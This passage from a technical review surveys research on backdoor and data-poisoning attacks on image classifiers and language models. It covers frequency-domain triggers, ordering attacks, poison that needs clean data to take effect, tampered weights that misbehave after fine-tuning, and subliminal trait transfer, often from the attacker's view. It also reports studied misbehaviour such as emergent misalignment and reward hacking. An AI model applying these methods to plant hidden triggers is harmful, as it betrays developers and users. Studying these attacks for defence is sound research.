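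These traces are easy to detect. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to separate clean images from images they had damaged with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. Although the classifier had never seen a real trigger, it caught an average of 98.50% of triggered images across eight kinds of trigger and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given raw pixels caught 1.38% of images with a BadNets patch, while one given the images' frequencies caught 90.50%.

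The results for false alarms are weaker. Half of the test images were clean, so the false alarm rates can be calculated from the reported accuracies. They are about 2% for clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 12% for clean traffic signs. If 1% of a collection of traffic signs were poisoned, the filter would discard about 12 clean images for every poisoned one. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs, and about 17% after it was adjusted with 100 clean signs.

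An attacker can avoid leaving the trace. Zeng and colleagues built a smooth trigger by following the gradients of an already trained classifier towards a target label and removing the high image frequencies at every step. With a poison fraction of 10%, the trigger's success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, when the network's training accuracy on the whole task was still below 30%. Triggers made by blurring the high frequencies out of ordinary patches and pictures took longer to learn and had an average success rate of only 75.54%.

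The optimised trigger was probably learned so much faster because it was close to an adversarial example. It already pushed a clean model towards the target label, so the new network could likely learn it with features it was acquiring anyway. Smoothness can't explain the difference, because both kinds of trigger were smooth.

### Choosing the frequencies a model is sensitive to

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) uses a clean model's sensitivities more directly. The attacker runs the training for the victim and so knows the architecture and the data. The attacker first trains a clean model, then adds a faint wave of a single frequency to its input images and counts the model's errors. After repeating this for every frequency, the attacker picks the ones that cause the most errors and overwrites them with fixed values in the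 poisoned images.

On ImageNet with a poison fraction of 1%, this trigger succeeded 87.74% of the time. Two triggers that used randomly chosen frequencies and changed the image by about the same amount succeeded 53.91% and 56.88% of the time. Two that used the least sensitive frequencies succeeded 22.58% and 0.31% of the time, even though the second changed the image far more than any other trigger. With 2% poison, that second trigger succeeded 92.81% of the time, so sensitivity mattered most when there was little poison.

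Hammoud and Ghanem note that the random and least sensitive selections generally included low frequencies, which made those triggers easier to see, so the sensitive frequencies were not simply the low ones. When they measured the sensitivities again after poisoning, the model trained on the least sensitive frequencies had become extremely sensitive to them. A finished model's sensitivities therefore partly reflect the trigger it was trained on.

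### FreqDoor and the case for spectral bias

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about images or write captions for them. The trigger mixes the strengths of some image frequencies from a second picture into the original, leaving the positions of the original's edges and shapes mostly intact. When the model is given an image with the trigger, it inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal caption. The attacker needs a lot of control. He has the model's weights, poisons 40% of the training pairs, and retrains only the component that connects the image part of the model to the language part.

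Once the models were trained, Prodhan and colleagues restricted the trigger to one band of image frequencies at a time and measured how often it still worked.

| | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, success rate | 50.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA, success rate | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BLIP-2, success rate | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Closeness to the clean image (PSNR) | 29.2 dB | 45.6 dB | 47.7 dB |

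They conclude that the backdoor relies mainly on low frequencies, although using them makes the change more visible. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the low-band trigger changed the images more. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is higher when two images are closer, and every 10 dB less means ten times the squared difference. The low-band trigger therefore changed a typical pixel roughly seven to eight times as much as the other two. This is expected when the same percentage of each band is mixed in, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

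Another of their experiments shows how much the size of the change matters. They varied the trigger's strength without restricting it to one of these bands. On InstructBLIP, it succeeded 31.6% of the time at 33.0 dB and 84.4% at 27.8 dB. The low-band trigger succeeded 50.4% of the time at 29.2 dB, about what we would expect from its size alone. At 46 or 48 dB, a trigger in any band might well have failed.

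Blurring also gives mixed results. It mainly removes high image frequencies, so a backdoor that used only low frequencies should survive it. On one set of captions, blurring cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 75.9% on InstructBLIP, but from 98.4% to 8.5% on LLaVA.

Even a clear result for low frequencies would not be evidence of spectral bias. Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns, while this test measures what a model responds to after training on one particular trigger. To test learning order, an experiment would train separate models on triggers of equal size in different frequency bands and compare how quickly each backdoor appeared. Spectral bias also concerns the frequency of the function being learned, rather than that of the image. The rule for a fixed trigger is smooth whatever the trigger's image frequency, so networks should learn it early in every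 band.

That prediction fits the nine attacks of Li and colleagues, where networks learned the sharp-edged BadNets patch faster than SIG's smooth wave, though SIG's poisoned images also had correct labels, which makes its trigger harder to learn. It may also fit Dynamic, where an image with its own trigger gets the target label but some images with another image's trigger keep their true label. The network therefore has to learn a rule that depends on whether trigger and image match. Such a rule probably varies faster with the input, and the decoy took longer to learn it. But simplicity bias predicts the same thing, and none of these experiments measured the frequency of the learned function. They give good evidence that networks learn simple, consistent triggers early, but hardly any evidence that spectral bias is the reason.

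### Simulating the training run, and reordering it

Someone who knows the training procedure well enough can calculate which poison will work best. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, do this with an approximation that replaces the whole training run with one formula. The neural tangent kernel $K(x, x')$ compares the gradients of the network's output on two images, and so measures how far a small training step on one image moves the output on the other. For a very wide network trained on squared error, and leaving aside its initial output, the trained network's answer on a new image $x$ is

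$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,y$$

where $X$ stands for all the training images, including the poisoned ones, and $y$ for their labels. The attacker can differentiate this formula to find out how changing a pixel in a poisoned image would affect the answer on triggered test images. He adjusts the poison accordingly and repeats, without training the network again at each step.

In experiments on selected classes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the optimised poison in one setting reached a 90% success rate with a tenth as many poisoned examples as the standard attack. The formula strictly holds only for lazy training, in which the gradients it compares hardly change. The attacked models were ordinary deep networks, so the formula evidently approximated their training well enough to be useful.

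In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) control only the order in which a network sees its training data, leaving every image and label unchanged. Networks usually train on small batches, and a random order keeps the batches' gradients close to the average for the whole data set. An attacker who has compromised the software that loads the data can choose the batches instead. Shumailov and colleagues found that a single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could slow learning or even erase earlier progress.

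The same control can plant a backdoor. The attacker writes down a batch of triggered images that he would like the network to train on, and computes its gradient, if necessary on a surrogate. He then searches the clean data for a batch $B$ that makes

$$\big\|\nabla L(\text{triggered batch}) - \nabla L(B)\big\|$$

as small as possible. Training on $B$ moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the triggered images would have done. Filters that look for suspiciously easy examples can't find any poison here, because every example is genuine. A developer who suspects this attack has to check how the batches were drawn.

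## Fine-tuning experiments on which explanation a language model prefers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure Python code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

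*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control experiments. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests didn't have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The model learned to write the same insecure code whether or not the user had asked for it, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that bad intentions best explain insecure code nobody asked for, but not insecure code requested for a class. At least two rules fit the original data, "write insecure code when asked for code" and "act maliciously", and fine-tuning reinforced something like the second.

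The benign purpose did not fully prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues put unrelated questions inside a request for help with class materials, which made them resemble the training prompts. GPT-4.1, a later model trained on the educational data, gave misaligned answers to these embedded questions 7.1% of the time, but almost never to the plain questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the embedded questions only 0.3% of the time.

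### Why the broad explanation wins

One reason may be that the model already contains a suitable character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to GPT-4o's base model, which has had no chat training. The feature that most effectively steered the finished model towards misalignment responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories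 about villains and domination.

This fits the compression account of simplicity bias. A model trained on text about many villains needs few extra bits to act like one, while acting like one only when writing code requires the same character plus a condition. Nobody has counted those bits, but Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

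Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They checked whether any run produced a model that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added test questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more it misbehaved in general.

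Narrower solutions do exist, but ordinary training doesn't reach them, just as it doesn't reach the robust networks for clustered data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained only three consecutive layers of a model at a time. When they trained the last three layers, models that had thoroughly learned to give unsafe medical advice gave less unsafe advice on other subjects than models trained in the first three layers.

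### What an attacker could predict

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much of a behaviour spreads. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of unsafe answers on the subject used for training and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on another subject. Across five models and many training settings, the two shares lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

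Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose more training raises the share of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%, an increase of one standard deviation, and that 10% of the do-it-yourself answers were unsafe before. The first slope predicts a rise to 26%, and the second to 18%.

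An attacker could fit such a line on their own models and use it to forecast the effect on someone else's. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) but only 67% for unsafe advice. One model's slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The victim's usual choices, such as how strongly to restrain the weights, hardly changed the slope. The choice of which layers to train did change it for unsafe advice, but the victim makes that choice.

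How far a learned behaviour spreads also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins. When models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", it spread to most other prompts, but when they learned it under some of the other prompts, it stayed largely confined to the prompt used in training.

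Before any fine-tuning, the researchers compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. Larger differences tended to precede narrower learned behaviour, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models, which account for about half and a third of the variation. Someone with the starting weights could therefore roughly predict how narrow a planted behaviour would be before training the model. Developers can also influence what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful answers, a penalty for drifting from a reference persona cut cheating on coding tasks from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%.

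Forecasts for individual questions are weaker. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activity before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the differences between questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. An attacker can therefore expect some broad misbehaviour, but would have to test the attack first to know how much and where.

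### Clean data that hides the misbehaviour

Victims rarely fine-tune on poisoned data alone. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient and harmless recipes for other dishes. When fish recipes made up 20% of the mix, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip.

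The same happened with insecure code. Even when it made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o's rate of misalignment on standard questions stayed below 0.4%. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing, leaving a rate of 0.41% under that prompt.

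A cue can switch the behaviour on even when it tells the model to do the opposite. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used data that had previously led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler. They added a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, so that the training would tie the persona to the instruction. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt and nearly always did with it. They also made the claim at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently learned to respond more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

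In all these experiments, the poisoned data alone would have made the model misbehave, and the clean data only narrowed the range of prompts on which it did so.

### Clean data that completes the backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned training data that had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor when combined with clean data. In each of the paper's four main experiments, all the poisoned examples share a trigger, and the clean examples pose the same kind of task without the trigger.

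| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Trait, poison only | Trait, clean data added | Trait without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 5,000 lists of numbers | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | 600 obsolete names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | A system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
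| MNIST digits | 500 mislabelled digits | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The last two columns are for the mixtures with clean data. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters.

The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. Such lists can still carry a trait through subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between related models through data with no visible connection to it. A second copy, without the instruction, wrote 100,000 lists for users with other names or none. A model fine-tuned on Michael's lists alone never answered in German. One fine-tuned on both sets answered most of Michael's ordinary questions in German and everyone else's in English.

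More clean data also means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken. The rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it never exceeded 4.0%. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was 0% again when all were poisoned. Repeating the experiment gave only 36.7% at 30% poison, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

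**Bird names.** The poisoned answers were names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. Earlier work had found that training on such names makes GPT-4.1 answer all sorts of questions like someone from the nineteenth century, but hardly affects smaller models. Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still used. Qwen3-8B then adopted the nineteenth-century persona for Michael, and so did Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, at a rate of 77.3%. In a control run with the same number of steps and examples, but only 100 poisoned examples, Gemma's rate was 7.7%.

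The persona rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a researcher reread 220 of the Gemma answers it had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. The others mostly contained scattered old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

In the **reward hacking** experiment, the poisoned answers cheat on small tasks by gaming the stated grading criterion. Their system prompt, which serves as the trigger, says that passing the grading script is the only goal. Developers use such prompts hoping the model will cheat only when asked to. The trait is general misalignment, such as suggesting identity theft to someone who needs money. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers under this prompt were misaligned 4.3% of the time. Training on the poison alone added 2.4 points, while the mixture added 11.4 points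 with a fifth as much poison and the same number of training steps. A related prompt that wasn't in the training data and didn't mention cheating brought out part of the effect (9.5%).

The experiment on MNIST digits shows the effect of clean data most clearly. The researchers took a small network that could already read digits and fine-tuned it on digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network learned to answer 7 for digits from 0 to 4, even for 83.5% of those without the patch. It had learned to associate the label with the digits' shapes, so a patch on an 8 rarely had any effect. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 ruled out shape as an explanation for the label and left only the patch. The network then also answered 7 for patched digits that had never been poisoned. Adding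 9,000 more of the other four digits instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

In the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, a few images whose digit didn't match the label were enough to make a network learn the vehicles. The same correction works for the attacker here, because it rules out the easy explanation that was keeping the model from learning the trigger.

The attack works only if the clean data resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists of numbers with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the bird-name experiments, the clean data that worked best was the modern names of the same birds that were in the poison. Mixing unrelated data with suitable clean data weakened the effect but didn't remove it. An attacker would need to know what kind of examples the victim already has, or supply the clean examples too, and there would be no reason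 to filter those out.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. Their version has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples.

Set the amount of the trait in a poisoned example to 1. Let $t$ be the part that the student attributes to the task and $g$ the part it attributes to the trigger. On a poisoned example the prediction is $t + g$, which should equal 1. On a clean example it should be 0, but it is $\sqrt{q}\,t$, where $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

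$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. The constant $c$ is much larger than $a$ because a single name is a much weaker feature than a whole task. A weaker feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect, which increases the penalty.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $t$ and $g$ are both zero, which gives

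$$n_p(1-t-g) = (a+q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g$$

So the task's part is $t = cg/(a+qn_c)$, and the part that the student fails to fit is $1-t-g = cg/n_p$. Together with $g$ these must add up to 1:

$$g + \frac{c\,g}{n_p} + \frac{c\,g}{a+q\,n_c} = 1$$

An ordinary chat prompt with the trigger doesn't contain the task, so only $g$ has an effect there. Calling it $L$, the share of the trait that gets through, we have

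$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The paper illustrates this with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. Suppose there are 5,000 poisoned examples and any clean data is of exactly the same kind, so $q = 1$. Without clean data, the last fraction is $1{,}500/50 = 30$ and $L$ is about 0.03. The student attributes 96% of the trait to the task, where nobody chatting with it will notice. With 100,000 clean examples, the fraction falls to 0.015 and $L$ rises to 0.76.

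The formula also explains why unrelated data doesn't help, since $q = 0$ leaves the last fraction at 30. It also explains why a minimum amount of poison is necessary, because $L$ can't exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is. That limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 0.25 for 500.

The internal activity of two of the students partly supports this account. In the student trained only on poison, the activity had shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In the student trained on the mixture, it had shifted six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and for other names the shift was almost at right angles to the German direction.

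### What the formula leaves out

Two results contradict the formula. Without any clean data, Gemma began to answer Michael in German after 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it always did. The formula predicts that poison alone never works, because $L$ stays below $a/(a+c)$, about 0.03, for any $n_p$. In a further experiment, in which a misaligned model wrote the lists, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave only 26%. The formula predicts that more examples of both kinds always help.

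The position of the peak doesn't fit well either. For a training set of fixed size, the formula predicts a peak at a poison fraction of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half when $q$ is 1. The observed peak at about 30% would require $q$ to be about 0.2, although the clean prompts differed from the poisoned ones almost only in the name.

Networks train on small batches, which the formula does not account for. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, the German answers appeared only when batches contained an average of at least 0.64 poisoned lists. With smaller batches, the rate of German answers was 0%, even though there were more training steps.

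The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, made the biggest difference. Most of the runs used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With AdamW, Gemma answered Michael in German 88% to 98% of the time. With plain gradient descent on small batches (SGD), it never did, at any of three learning rates. In the bird-name experiment, SGD transmitted some of the persona, but about equally for Michael (8.8%) and for others (10.1%). Clarke and colleagues can't rule out that the SGD runs were too short. If they were long enough, the preference for the trigger comes partly from AdamW, and someone who knows only the model and the data can't rely on it.

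They also failed to find the effect with risky financial advice, which misaligned the model without clean data, much as insecure code does. The language models were small, and nearly all the runs trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) instead of the whole model. When the researchers did train all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor appeared but then vanished in six of nine runs. The result is still a problem for anyone who screens data, because a suspicious batch could have no visible effect on a test model trained on it alone, yet plant a backdoor as part of the full training set.

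### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to whether poisoning worked. Their main experiments poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 such documents in the training data. They found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, regardless of its size or the amount of clean text, but 100 weren't.

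They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This doesn't contradict Clarke and colleagues, because Souly and colleagues never tested poison without clean examples for contrast. Pretraining data is full of ordinary text that continues normally, and in the fine-tuning experiments every poisoned example had a counterpart, in which the model was trained to refuse a harmful request without the trigger. The regression formula also describes that situation. Once $n_c$ is large, the last fraction disappears and $L$ depends only on $n_p$, the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. The scaling laws for triggers don't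 predict this, because they use the average error, whereas the regression weighs the sum of the errors against a fixed penalty. The match is only suggestive, since nobody fitted the formula to these experiments and it has no term for model size.

The two papers' results on batches look harder to reconcile. To contain one poisoned document on average, a batch for the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers use far smaller batches, so nearly all of the model's batches contained no poison, yet the attack still worked. Perhaps a page of gibberish changes the weights so strongly that one exposure at a time is enough, whereas a list of numbers carries only a weak signal of German. In their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into each batch. They suspect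 that its success depends on the number of separate training steps that include poison.

It is not known whether these backdoors would reach users. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained to switch to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't put any of their pretrained models through the safety training that a commercial model gets.

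### Behaviour that appears after the user's own fine-tuning

The attacker can also tamper with the model's weights, without poisoning the victim's data. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally when published but misbehave after users fine-tune them on harmless data they choose themselves. In effect, the attacker simulates a typical fine-tuning run and picks starting weights that the run will change in a way that produces the behaviour he wants.

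The table gives the percentage of answers that show the planted behaviour, before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four public data sets. In the first two rows the behaviour is mentioning "McDonald" in answers to unrelated questions, and in the last two it is complying with harmful requests.

| Model | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
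| Llama-3.2-1B, tampered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Phi-2, tampered | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tampered | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The last row shows that harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards even without an attacker. Advertising failed on general instructions because the training answers directly contradict it. A third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, was harder to plant for a similar reason and reached at most 25.2%.

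Gloaguen and colleagues report mixed results on how well the attack withstands the user's choices, though they call it remarkably robust to them. In the advertising test on Llama-3.2-1B with medical questions, the attack's success rate under the usual settings averaged 43.6% over five runs. Doubling the learning rate reduced this to 0.6%, and dividing it by five reduced it to 4.8%. Using LoRA gave a rate of 8.8%. Replacing AdamW with SGD gave 0.4%, probably in part because SGD changes the weights very little at such a low learning rate. These drops may not matter to an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of strangers to fine-tune, since many of them will keep the default settings.

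The tampering also lowered the same model's score on a set of school science questions from 59.0% to 51.6%, though a user without an untampered copy for comparison would hardly notice. The largest model attacked had three billion parameters, because the rehearsals take a lot of computation. Safety tests on the published model can't detect the attack, but the behaviour emerges within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so users who repeat the tests on their own fine-tuned version have a good chance of catching it.

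## Experiments on hidden signals passed between related models

*Homeopathic Learning* used lists of numbers to teach a student model to answer Michael in German. Cloud and colleagues had discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. An attacker could use it to poison a data set without making any single example look wrong. At first the effect seemed to work only if the attacker and the victim used the same model, but later experiments show that this depends on the kind of data.

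### The number lists

In the best-known experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a model that it loves owls. They ask this model, the teacher, to continue lists such as "693, 738, 556", and discard any answer that isn't just numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. After training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

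In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists for each animal, and a version of Llama then named the teacher's animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the lists, but this didn't reveal the trait. They also found that the preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why a student moves toward its own teacher

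Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. For small changes, the two models' outputs differ by $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

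$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying by $\Delta$ shows whether this step points toward the teacher:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2$$

The result is never negative, and is positive whenever the teacher's outputs have changed. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this as the core of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher acquired the trait in a single gradient step, the student's step also reduces the error on the trait, even though the student never sees an example of it.

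A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start matters. Both weights start at 0, the strength of the trait is $a$, and the unrelated output is $a + b$. Training the teacher raises $a$ to 1, so its output rises to 1. The student is trained only to match this output, which raises both of its weights to 0.5 and gives it half of the trait. If the student is instead a different model whose unrelated output is $b - a$, matching the teacher's output raises $b$ to 0.5 and lowers $a$ to $-0.5$, so the student moves away from the trait.

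In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so a student with different starting weights has a different $J$. The product above can then be positive or negative. The two models' outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and much of the training removes those differences. The argument therefore neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out when the starting weights differ.

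Small image networks show the effect clearly. A teacher network with a few extra, untrained outputs learns to read handwritten digits. A student network starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. In Zhang and Chen's version, with six extra outputs, the student usually read digits nearly as well as the teacher. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the effect required shared starting weights.

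Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the theorem covers only the first step. Zhang and Chen found that students did worse again once the teacher had moved too far from that point. The theorem also doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires. In another of their experiments, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. The student made the same mistake 41% as often as the teacher in a narrow network with one hidden layer, but hardly ever in small convolutional networks, presumably because reading digits and recognising clothes depended on largely separate changes to the weights.

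### Number lists between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a teacher and student's shared history matter. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with several versions pretrained from different random weights or on the same text in a different order. They compared each student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased teacher's lists.

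| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but little transfer occurs without them. The last column overstates the typical gain because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

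Some of the signal lies in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B, another open model. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers across lists destroyed most of the effect, so the order and context of the numbers probably matter more in those models.

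When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished lists, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But these included the probability of the animal's name, so the signal was barely hidden. In a related test, the researchers left the animal names out of the comparison, and almost none of the signal passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

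### Three explanations of the signal

The argument from shared weights doesn't explain how a list of numbers comes to carry a love of owls. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose **log-linearity**. They assume that one can represent each system prompt $s$ by a vector $\phi(s)$, and each pair of a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$ by a vector $\psi(p,r)$, so that

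$$\log \Pr(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r)$$

The vectors have around 10,000 entries. The owl prompt $s$ changes the log-probability of a response $r$ by about $(\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing))\cdot\psi(p,r)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for no system prompt. Lists written under the owl prompt are on average slightly more likely with it than without it, so this product is positive on average. Fine-tuning on many such lists moves the student's default $\phi(\varnothing)$ toward $\phi(s)$, and the student behaves as if it had the prompt. Contributions of 0.01 from each of 10,000 examples add up to 100, whereas with random signs they would typically total only about 1 in either direction.

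An attacker can do this without writing any data. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing data sets of preferred and rejected answers and kept the examples where a chosen system prompt most strengthened the preference. A student trained on one such subset, which contained no Spanish, answered in Spanish. The effects also passed between model families, as expected if $\psi$ is nearly the same in all of them, an assumption that Syla and Li (2026) state in lecture notes of the same title. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected data for sycophancy and misalignment in the same way, and these traits also transferred to different student models.

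In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed a **steering vector** for each trait, which is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated it from the average change that the system prompt makes to the teacher's activity. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its lists, the student learned almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the prompt. When they added the vector without the prompt, the student did learn the trait. Training shifted the student's activity in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

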